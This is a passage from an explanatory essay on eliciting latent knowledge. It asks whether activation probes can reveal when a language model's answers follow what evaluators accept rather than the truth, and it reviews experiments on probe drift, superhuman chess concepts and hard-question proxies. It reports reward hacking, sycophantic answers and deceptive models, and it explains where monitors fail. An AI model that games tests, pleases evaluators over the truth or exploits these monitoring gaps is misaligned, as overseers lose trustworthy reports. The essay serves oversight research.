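This training might produce a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the room. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give identical answers on the training scenes, but when a fake diamond fools everyone watching, the direct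 translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Since the answers in training can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, some proposed remedies depend on how the reporter computes its answers. One remedy penalizes the reporter during training for each further part of the predictor's computation that it uses. The direct translator should receive a smaller penalty because it needs only the computation up to the point where the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, while the human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor produces at the very end.

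In the counterexample, a careful thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft itself is not yet certain. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter can stop earlier than the direct translator and so receives a smaller penalty, but it is wrong whenever the theft goes ahead.

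The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for better remedies in 2022 and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) groups most of them into families and gives counterexamples. ARC rejects a remedy once someone can describe a possible case in which it fails. The counterexamples therefore make it hard to be confident that ordinary training wouldn't produce a human simulator, but they don't establish that it would, or how often.

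### An argument with four premises

For a disagreement to reveal that a language model has learned the evaluator's rule, four things need to be true:

1. Training has taught the model to give answers that evaluators accept, including on questions they get wrong.
2. The model still represents the truth about those questions.
3. The internal reading follows that representation.
4. The reading stays accurate through any training that takes place after the probe is fitted.

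If all four premises hold, the answer will be wrong, the reading will be right, and the two will disagree. But if each premise is assigned a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is only about 0.41.

### Whether training teaches the wrong rule

Little direct evidence shows that ordinary training for approval teaches the evaluator's rule, and the study by Wen and colleagues had serious faults. But models clearly sometimes replace a right answer with one that pleases the user.

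It is easier to show that correct labels can teach some wrong rule. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments, all correctly labeled, of whether a German news text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock measures the results in d′, where 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and negative values mean a reversed ranking.

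The trained model's answers were almost perfect on new texts of the kind it was trained on, and good on articles from a local newspaper (2.18, or an AUROC of about 0.94) and textbook summaries (1.39, or 0.84). But on short chat messages they scored −0.58, or about 0.34, so the model tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. A version trained on random labels scored −0.21. The properties that distinguish AI news from human news apparently don't distinguish chat messages in the same way, and nothing in the training data could have taught the model this. The failure has the same structure as when a model learns an evaluator's rule, although here no evaluator made a mistake for the model to learn.

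Training can also repair answers. Laubrock tested the base version of another model, Apertus, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Its answers largely ranked false statements above true ones (−0.88), although a probe on its activations separated the two perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, its answers ranked them almost perfectly. But post-training (all the training that turns a base model into an assistant) made answers about who wrote a text worse in 14 of 18 comparisons across six model families.

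Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge authorship. This suggests that training tends to improve the judgments it includes and may distort others, though a search of two datasets can't establish this. If that is right, judgments about superhuman content are at particular risk of distortion, because nobody can supply correct examples of it.

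### Whether the model still represents the truth

ARC's predictor has to represent tampering to predict the video correctly. A language model that judges proof steps may have no task that requires it to represent their validity. If training rewards the model only for getting the evaluators' approval, it may never compute whether a step is valid.

Some of the best recent evidence that models represent what is wrong with their output comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut that doesn't achieve the task's purpose, such as copying an answer key. Reward hacking resembles the evaluator's rule, except that an automatic test judges the output instead of a person.

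In September 2026, *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The researchers found the signal's direction by taking a difference of means over simple invented code examples. To see what else the direction responds to, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that cheated at converting images by hiding information in them. Probes for the signal caught cheating that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning had missed, and they worked on tasks well beyond the data used to fit them.

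This is good evidence that models represent something like gaming a test while they do it. (Some of the signal may reflect the topic of testing, since Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests.) It is weaker evidence that they represent the right answer. A model could represent "this will pass the check" without representing whether a proof step is valid, just as a student who copies from an answer key knows it is cheating but may not know how to solve the problem.

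*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) also looked for signs of reward hacking in activations while a model was still writing. But a post on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, reports that probes hardly help when the cheating is already visible in the output. Subtle hacks, where a probe would be most useful, almost never appeared in that experiment.

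*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, March 2026) reports contrary evidence from two small models that gave nearly the same hostile replies to one kind of question. One was meant to represent its hostility as harmful, and the other to represent it as helpful. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the lying model 96% of the time, the sincere one 21% of the time, and an unmodified model 33% of the time.

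If a model represents a false claim as true, an accurate reading of that representation will agree with the model's wrong answer. Comparing the two detects only conflict between them, so it will miss a sincere error. This holds even though the task was artificial, the probe had a high false-alarm rate (33%), and it is hard to verify that a model of this size sincerely believes anything.

Further training can produce sincere errors by accident. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained chat models on invented documents and then asked them about things the documents didn't mention. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The gap between truth-probe readings for real and made-up things also shrank, from 30 percentage points to about 10. Because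 the answers and the readings both got worse, comparing them would have missed much of the damage.

### How training moves activations away from a probe

Even if the model represents the truth, some probes detect the expected answer instead. Assistant training may make this problem worse, because Ying and colleagues found that it moves the truth direction for answers changed to please a user away from other truth directions. Of the known cases, these answers are the most similar to answers that follow the evaluator's rule.

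Training the model after the probe is fitted causes a separate problem. It changes the model's weights to improve the output, without keeping the activations fixed. If an early layer starts to represent truth along a different direction and later layers adjust to match, the model's answers may stay the same, but the probe will still use the old direction.

The earlier two-number probe, which added the two numbers and subtracted 3, shows two ways this can go wrong. Suppose further training adds 2 to every first number and 1 to every second number. Every score rises by 3, so the true statements now score 5 and 4 and the false ones 1 and 2. The probe still ranks the true statements above the false ones, but it calls them all true because every score is above zero.

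Suppose instead that training reverses the sign of the second number. The true statements move to (3, −2) and (1, −3), and the false ones to (1, 0) and (0, −2). The old probe scores the true statements −2 and −5 and gives the false ones the same two scores, so it does no better than guessing. A new probe that subtracts the second number instead of adding it separates the statements perfectly, so the information is still there.

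Both problems occur in real models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted probes for four safety-related properties, such as whether a request is harmful, and left them unchanged while two models went through routine updates. The probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in more than 40% of cases after fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights, and in under 4% after the weights were stored at lower precision. Probes refitted to the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

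Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a problem with the probes' cut-off. They set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then switched to updated versions of the models. In the worst of 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from about 1% to 15%. No AUROC changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only this measure of ranking would have missed the increase.

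Refitting a probe doesn't always fully restore its score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. An unchanged probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes on a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps.

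These probes mostly measure properties other than truth, and the evidence on truth is more encouraging. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a truth direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B changed the true-or-false outputs of the post-trained versions about as well as directions fitted on those versions. Nutter and colleagues reused truth probes fitted before the models were trained on invented documents. On statements about what is real or fictional, AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama-3.3-70B, but from 0.84 to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B. Some of Qwen's drop probably reflects changed beliefs rather than drift.

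The token position a probe reads from may explain part of the variation. Laubrock moved authorship probes between base models and their post-trained versions. On the tokens of the text, the probes' average d′ fell by at most 0.15 at any depth. At the position where the answer forms, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the probes on the text were at their maximum score, which could hide small losses, but the difference between the two positions is large. A probe at the end of a proof step should therefore lose less performance after the model is trained further than one placed just before the model outputs YES or NO.

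A developer can also refit the probe after each round of training, or use unlabelled text to learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan found that such a map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, as measured by AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, one common kind of map still left the false-alarm rate far from its target every time.

### Which cases the comparison flags

The earlier example of 100 hard steps, 20 of which evaluators would misjudge, shows what the comparison can catch. Suppose a model follows the evaluators' rule exactly, so its answers are right on 80 steps and wrong on 20. Suppose also that the probe reads the model's representation perfectly, and that this representation is right on 76 of those 80 steps and on 15 of the other 20.

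| Stated answer | Internal reading | Steps | Result | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76 | Silent | The honest rule, or the evaluator's rule where evaluators are right |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Flagged | The evaluator's rule in a model that still represents the truth |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Flagged | The evaluator's rule in a model that is mistaken where evaluators are right, or a probe that has drifted |
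| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Silent | A sincere error, or a probe that has also learned the evaluator's rule |

The model follows the wrong rule on all 100 steps, but the comparison flags only 19. It does not flag 76 of the others because the wrong rule gives the right answer there. The same is true of almost any question that people can check, so a long record of agreement on checkable questions is poor evidence that a model learned the honest rule.

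The four steps with a right answer and a wrong reading are awkward in a different way. The disagreement correctly indicates that the model isn't reporting what it represents, but anyone who trusted the reading over the answer would be misled about the proof. Without an answer key, these four look just like the 15, and the five shared errors look just like the 76. (A biased cut-off can also produce disagreements in a model that hasn't learned the wrong rule at all.)

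### When the probe learns the evaluator's rule

A truth probe is a reporter in ARC's sense, usually trained on examples that people have labelled. On those examples, the rules "report what is true" and "report what people would accept" nearly always give the same answer, so both fit the probe's training data as well as they fit the model's.

A linear probe has one advantage over ARC's reporter, which is that it is too simple to work out what a person would conclude. It can therefore follow the evaluator's rule only if the model already represents the evaluator's verdict in a form the probe can read. But a model that has learned to give acceptable answers probably does represent that verdict, and may represent it more prominently than the truth.

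Laubrock's chat messages provide a small example of a probe and a model making the same mistakes. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, probes fitted to correct labels on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages backwards, with AUROCs of about 0.34 to 0.37. Probes fitted on the chat messages themselves typically reached about 0.83, so the activations did contain the information needed to rank them correctly. After OLMo 2 had learned from correctly labelled news, its answers on the chat messages were reversed, and they tended to follow the scores of a probe fitted on news in the original model. Checking those answers against that probe would often have shown agreement.

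## Whether knowledge beyond human reach would be readable

A probe can help with claims beyond human knowledge only if the model represents whether they are true, and in a form the probe can read. In 2022 Collin Burns, lead author on the Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) paper, argued that a sufficiently capable language model would probably meet both conditions. Burns said the paper was no evidence for this. It used questions that people can answer, and Burns guessed that the models of the time represented roughly what a person would call true and nothing more.

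### Why a model might represent it

Burns imagined a future model, GPT-n, that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became good at predicting future articles, it would in an important sense understand the world better than any person. Burns made two claims to support the idea that this knowledge would include a representation of truth.

The first is about what the model would output. Suppose someone had a list of very hard questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't, along with the right answers. (Nobody could write this list.) Burns expected that if a prompt contained several of these questions with their right answers, followed by a new question from the list, the model would answer the new one correctly too. After a run of right answers, a good predictor should predict another.

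The second claim is that the model would need to represent truth to do this. Language models represent the sentiment of a review because an angry first paragraph makes an angry second one more likely. Similarly, a model that represents whether a speaker has been right so far can better predict what the speaker will say next.

Ravfogel and colleagues later gave the second claim some support. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2% of the reported events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict, so one falsehood in an article is some evidence of another. Llama-3-8B seems to have learned something similar. When a prompt began with two false sentences, the correct ending of the next sentence was 4.55 times less probable than when it began with two true ones.

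They also worked out how much a model gains by tracking truth. Suppose a share ρ of texts is truthful, the rest contain random answers, and there are very many possible answers. Knowing which kind of text it is reading then improves the model's prediction of the next answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The gain is 1 bit when half the texts are truthful, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all of them are. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of their small models, a truth direction appeared even with 99.9% truthful texts, though it took longer, and none appeared with 100%.

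The formula also suggests a limit to Burns's argument. If no author in the training text knows the answer to some kind of question, truthful and untruthful authors are equally unreliable about it, so tracking the truth doesn't improve prediction. In the simplified world of Ravfogel and colleagues, "true" means the answer that usually follows a subject in the training data, so their result can't extend to facts missing from that data. Burns's argument applies better to news, because the people writing next year's articles will know what happened, than to a proof step that nobody will ever follow.

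Burns's partial answer was to change the prompt. If the prompt made it plausible that a truthful and superhumanly knowledgeable speaker had written the text, the model would benefit from working out what that speaker would say. Burns also thought it much easier to get a model to represent whether a sentence is true than to get it to output the answer, and a probe needs only the representation.

### Picking out the model's own view

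A model that predicts human text presumably also represents what a person would say. CCS might find this representation instead of the model's own view, since both assign opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Burns called such features "truth-like" and offered four hypotheses about how to find the right one.

The first is that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It might often be useful for a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would believe it, but it would seldom be useful to represent whether Bill Gates would believe it. The second is that researchers could list all of these features. For instance, they could find one feature with CCS, then search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The third is that the list includes the model's own view of whether a claim is true.

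The last hypothesis is that a few more bits of information would be enough to choose the right feature, and that these need not come from human labels. One bit distinguishes two candidates and three bits distinguish eight. Burns expected to need one to three bits, but thought that needing ten, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would not change the situation much.

### The confidence test

Burns proposed supplying the missing bit with questions that only the model can answer. People don't know the answers, so a feature for what a person would say should be near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own view should be close to 0 or 1.

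Here are three invented questions, with the probability of "yes" that each feature might give. The last column is for a model that predicts people will have firm opinions.

| Question | Model's own view | A person with no opinion | A person with firm opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a certain equation in 60 unknowns have a whole-number solution? | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Does a certain 40,000-line program ever stop? | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
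| Is step 212 of a certain machine-written proof valid? | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Average distance from 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The test works if the model expects people to have no opinion. One feature averages 0.45 away from 0.5 and the other only 0.02, so the first must be the model's own view.

If the model predicts that people will be sure of themselves, the distances are 0.45 and 0.43, and the test can't separate the two features even though they contradict each other on the program and the proof step. The test could also choose the wrong feature. A model with appropriate uncertainty might give 0.80, 0.25 and 0.30, an average distance of 0.25, and the overconfident person would then look more like the one who knows.

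When a reader raised this problem, Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. This is a good answer for the equation but a less good one for the proof step, because people do have opinions about a disputed step. Researchers would have to identify the right feature on questions like the equation and then trust it on questions like the proof step, and truth probes already transfer poorly to questions that take several steps.

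The probe also has to be fitted on other questions before the test. The CCS loss penalizes outputs near 0.5, so a probe fitted on the three questions in the table would tend to give outputs far from 0.5 for them, whatever feature it had picked up.

Even when the test works, it only rules out the views of a person who doesn't know the answer. Burns considered a model that also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Those answers would be just as confident on superhuman questions as the model's own view. Burns suggested telling the two views apart by using the fact that the misaligned system lies exactly where they differ. If it has to lie deliberately, the activations that simulate it should contain information about when it is lying, and should predict the differences better than the activations that represent the model's own view. Burns presented this as a rough sketch, and it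 seems hard to carry out because it requires separating the activations for each view.

Another reader proposed a check based on logic. If a feature marks both P and "if P, then Q" as true, it should also mark Q as true. Keeping a large set of claims consistent takes computation, and it is more useful for a model to do this for its own picture of the world than for an imagined character's. That seems plausible, but Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that other people's beliefs can be consistent too.

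### Knowledge that never reaches a sentence

One of Burns's worries about the proposal was that CCS was still unreliable, which Burns expected further work to fix. Another was that the method might find what a person would say, which the confidence test is meant to prevent.

The last and most serious worry is that a model could have a great deal of knowledge without ever computing whether a given English sentence is true. Burns's example was MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language. A language model might likewise use knowledge to predict text or choose actions without ever using it to evaluate whether a sentence is true.

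Suppose a model represents the location of each of two keys as 0 or 1, depending on which room the key is in, and a linear probe is used to test whether the sentence "The keys are in different rooms" is true. The sentence is true for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and false for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the true cases from the false ones, so the probe can get at most three of the four right, even though the activations contain everything needed to answer. If the model also computes a third number, which is 1 when the rooms differ and 0 when they match, a linear probe can read the answer perfectly, but the model will compute that number only if it is useful for its task.

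Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, mostly agreed with Burns, but this worry concerned him most. He thought the central question was how simply a model represents truth, not whether the search for it uses labels. In the keys example, the third number makes the representation simple. If a model represents truth along a single direction, reporting it is much simpler than nearly any way of cheating, and methods with and without labels should both find it. A linear probe can't itself calculate which answers would look true to people, so he was not very worried about rival features as long as truth was easy to read.

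When a model has knowledge that people lack, it could use that knowledge either to report the truth or to give whatever answer training rewards. Probes will tend to find the truth if it is simpler to decode than the rewarded answer. Christiano didn't find Burns's two claims very convincing on this point, because they show at most that the model represents the truth somehow. It is much less clear why a model would have a very simple representation of human-language claims about things people don't understand. Christiano expected the problem to get worse once models no longer learn mainly from human text, because human text ties what they represent to things people say.

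Christiano and Burns nevertheless gave fairly similar odds. Christiano thought reporting the truth was more likely than not to be the simpler option, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns estimated a 75% to 80% chance that models represent the truth of superhuman claims, and said most of this came from allowing for changes to the prompt or the training. These are informal guesses about slightly different hypotheses, and neither was based on an experiment.

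Christiano's argument seems stronger for a model that has only learned to predict text than for the assistant built from it. The assistant probably also represents the acceptable answer in a readable form.

### Hundreds of viewpoints

Burns's first hypothesis, that a model represents only a few truth-like features, also met resistance. Language models are good at role-play, so one critic suggested that researchers might find hundreds of these features instead of two or three, including the beliefs of a superhumanly well-informed anarcho-syndicalist and those of an equally well-informed mainstream liberal. These would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong.

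Eight or nine bits are enough to choose among a few hundred candidates, so the number of candidates alone might not be a problem. But another critic argued that there could be astronomically more. Suppose a model separately represents three groups of facts: everyday facts, politically disputed facts, and facts that no person knows. Each group has its own number, which is +1 for a true statement in that group and −1 for a false one. A probe can read each number as it is or with its sign reversed, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible probes, and every one of them gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. With 20 groups, there are more than a million such probes.

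A model with a limited number of weights can't compute exponentially many features separately, as someone objected, but a probe can combine 20 features that the model does compute in a million ways.

The harder problem is where to get the bits that determine the signs. Questions with known answers show which sign to use for everyday facts and for some of the disputed ones, but not for the third group, whose answers nobody knows. The confidence test can't determine that sign either. It would rule out a probe that ignores the third group, but a probe that reads the group backwards is just as confident as one that reads it correctly.

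There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. First, large models seem to represent simple facts on quite different subjects along a shared direction, which would be surprising if they kept every group separate. The sign can still change between contexts, as it did with Jayabahu's probes, which were right about allies and reversed about rivals. Second, claims in different groups can be logically connected. An unknown claim may imply something that people can check and find to be false. If a probe labels the unknown claim true but correctly labels the implied claim false, the logical check described above would catch the inconsistency.

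The second critic also proposed a way to avoid choosing a feature, which is to reject any claim that is false according to at least one consistent and prominent viewpoint. If the model's own view is among them, this filters out every claim that is false according to that view. But each added viewpoint can also increase the number of true claims rejected. If 200 viewpoints each independently led to the rejection of 5% of true claims, a true claim would have a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance of passing them all, or about 1 in 30,000. Real viewpoints overlap a great deal, so more true claims would pass, but the method is practical only if there are few viewpoints, which is the hypothesis in dispute.

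### Reading a superhuman chess player

Game-playing programs have already learned things that people don't know, so researchers can use them to study whether such knowledge is readable. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concept in its activations can't have been copied from human games or writing.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted a separate linear probe for each of a wide range of human chess concepts, at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others were scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, such as piece mobility. Many concepts were hard to read from the board itself or from an untrained network, but became much easier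 to read after about 32,000 training steps, usually by the middle layers.

As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, then harder. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board, also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have developed concepts that fit the human formulas behind these scores less well. If so, a probe fitted to a human concept may become less accurate just when people have more to learn from a system.

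McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The network probably represented the coming capture, which Stockfish's formula didn't account for because it scored the board as it stood. The probe's outputs were therefore arguably better evaluations of these positions than the Stockfish scores used as labels, even though they counted as errors.

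To find concepts that people don't have, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, needed a method without human labels. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it rated as worse, and searched for a direction v such that

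v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and removes irrelevant detail.

Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each direction's concept, then tested it on new positions. They removed the 97.6% of concepts that this training failed to teach. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could account for those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

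Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn what was left. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, thank them by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. These are the numbers of puzzles on which they chose AlphaZero's move:

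| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is only suggestive, because there were four players and no comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues point out that players at this level already do that. They did make this comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, and it learned much more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

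In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural square for the bishop. Schut and colleagues can describe the idea in each position, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for that concept have in common. Their method gives a direction and examples of it, but no description in words.

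The two studies are good evidence that a superhuman system can represent its knowledge simply enough for people to find some of it and learn from it. That counts against the pessimistic view that such knowledge must be hopelessly tangled. (The search could find only concepts that lie along a direction, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge has this form.)

The AlphaZero findings are much weaker evidence that "true" would be readable. AlphaZero's concepts are properties of board positions, and it doesn't process sentences that could be true or false. Its closest equivalent to a verdict is its estimate of who will win, which is one of its outputs and which training corrected against the results of real games. For a disputed proof step, the probe has to find the model's verdict on whether the step is correct.

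AlphaZero learned from wins, draws and losses, so its training also did not reward it for representing what a person would think of a move. Schut and colleagues could therefore use its preferences to find concepts without checking whether those preferences were shaped by what people would approve of. Burns's problem of distinguishing the truth from what people would accept did not arise in chess.

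## Experiments that stand in for questions nobody can check

Researchers can't score a probe without knowing the right answers, so they use hard questions whose answers they know to stand in for questions nobody can check. They hide those answers, build the probe with only the information they would have if nobody could check the questions, and then compare its readings with the hidden answers.

A researcher with 1,000 mathematics problems might fit the probe, pick a layer and set the cut-off using only the labels of the 250 easiest, and look at the other 750 labels only after that. If the probe is right on 80% of the harder problems, it might do about as well on problems that have no answer key, provided that those differ from the easy ones in much the same way as the harder ones do.

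The researcher has to make every choice without using the hidden labels. Using them to choose the sign of a CCS probe, for example, turns an accuracy of 30% into 70%. Trying every layer and reporting the one with the highest accuracy also inflates the result, but by less.

### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest of these experiments in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. When Bob has to decide whether one sentence contradicts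 another, he looks only for words like "not" and "never".

The main test fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The probes therefore had to cope with harder questions and with a model that was giving wrong answers. To measure success, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's knowledge a probe recovers:

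share recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is 0.53, the score at ranking answers by truth for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is 0.87, the score for a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

| Method | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
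|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CCS fitted on all the data | – | 15% |

The last row is the most discouraging. CCS needs no labels, so it can be fitted directly on the hard questions. But when Mallen and colleagues did that with both characters' prompts, it recovered far less than when they fitted it only on Alice's easy questions. Bob's answers may have added another consistent pattern that CCS could fit.

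The layer mattered too. In the middle layers, probes fitted on Alice's prompts mostly continued to track the truth when Bob was answering. In later layers, they sometimes tracked what the model was about to output, as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes did. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. For example, if guessing scores 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90 on Alice's easy questions, the chosen layer must score at least 0.88. The rule requires no hidden labels, but they proposed it partly because they had seen which layers transferred well in these same models, so the 75% is probably slightly too high.

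They also tried to detect Bob's prompts without deciding which answers were right. They recorded the probe's output at every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern for a new question was by comparison. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Some of this separation may come from the name in the prompt, because most scores were still between 0.7 and 0.9 on three sets of questions where the models behaved much the same for both characters.

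The experiment imitates superhuman content in two ways. Labels exist only for easy questions, and the model's answers to the hard ones are wrong. But it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because these models had two separate rules and the prompt showed which one was in use. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might always use one rule that doesn't track truth but gives wrong answers only where people can't check. There would then be no truthful Alice prompts on which to fit a probe. The Alice training examples also included correct answers to hard questions, which encouraged the models to work them out, but nobody could supply such answers for superhuman content.

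### Less convenient data

Most tests of this kind use data in which half the statements are true, each has a definite answer, and nothing in the text stands out more than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these conditions one at a time. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before any assistant training.

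They compared methods that only prompt the model against methods that probe its activations. The simplest prompting method asks the question and takes the logit margin. Bootstrapping puts the model's own predictions into the next prompt as worked examples and repeats this a few times. The probing methods included CCS and a simpler relative, PCA, which takes the direction along which the differences between the "True" and "False" versions vary most. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled comparisons of two numbers, such as "x is larger than y". For reference, they fitted probes and wrote prompts using the hidden labels.

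The first challenge added a feature more prominent than truth. The model judged which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was more correct. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's answer resembles the opinions that Farquhar and colleagues added to prompts, but here it also lowered the accuracy of prompting and the easy-to-hard probe.

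In a collection of political claims, each claim already had separate, unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning, so the researchers didn't need to add anything. When the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, the predictions of nearly every method matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for explicit content, or better.

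In the second challenge, most or all of the training examples had the same label. This is likely in practice, because someone looking for rare errors will mostly have correct examples. It affects CCS and PCA because they subtract the average activations. Suppose the activations contain a number that is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the solutions are correct, the average of this number over the texts ending in "True" is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If all the solutions are correct, every text ending in "True" has +1, so subtracting the average leaves 0 everywhere and removes the information about truth before the fitting starts.

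CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the training solutions were correct. By the same argument, they should also have failed when all the solutions were wrong, but they did about as well as they had on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

They then tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model reached an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 because it had learned from number comparisons instead of the unbalanced data. The same probe scored 0.67 on the 8B model.

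The third challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low ones, and opinions something in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from within the mathematics solutions:

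relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G is the scores of the mathematics solutions, P is the scores of the opinions, and μ is the average of each group. The result is 1 if every opinion gets the same middling score, and 0.5 if the opinions vary as much as the solutions and have the same average. Several methods ranked the solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none that worked without the hidden labels reached a relative confidence of 0.6, which means their confidence was about the same for political opinions as for mathematics.

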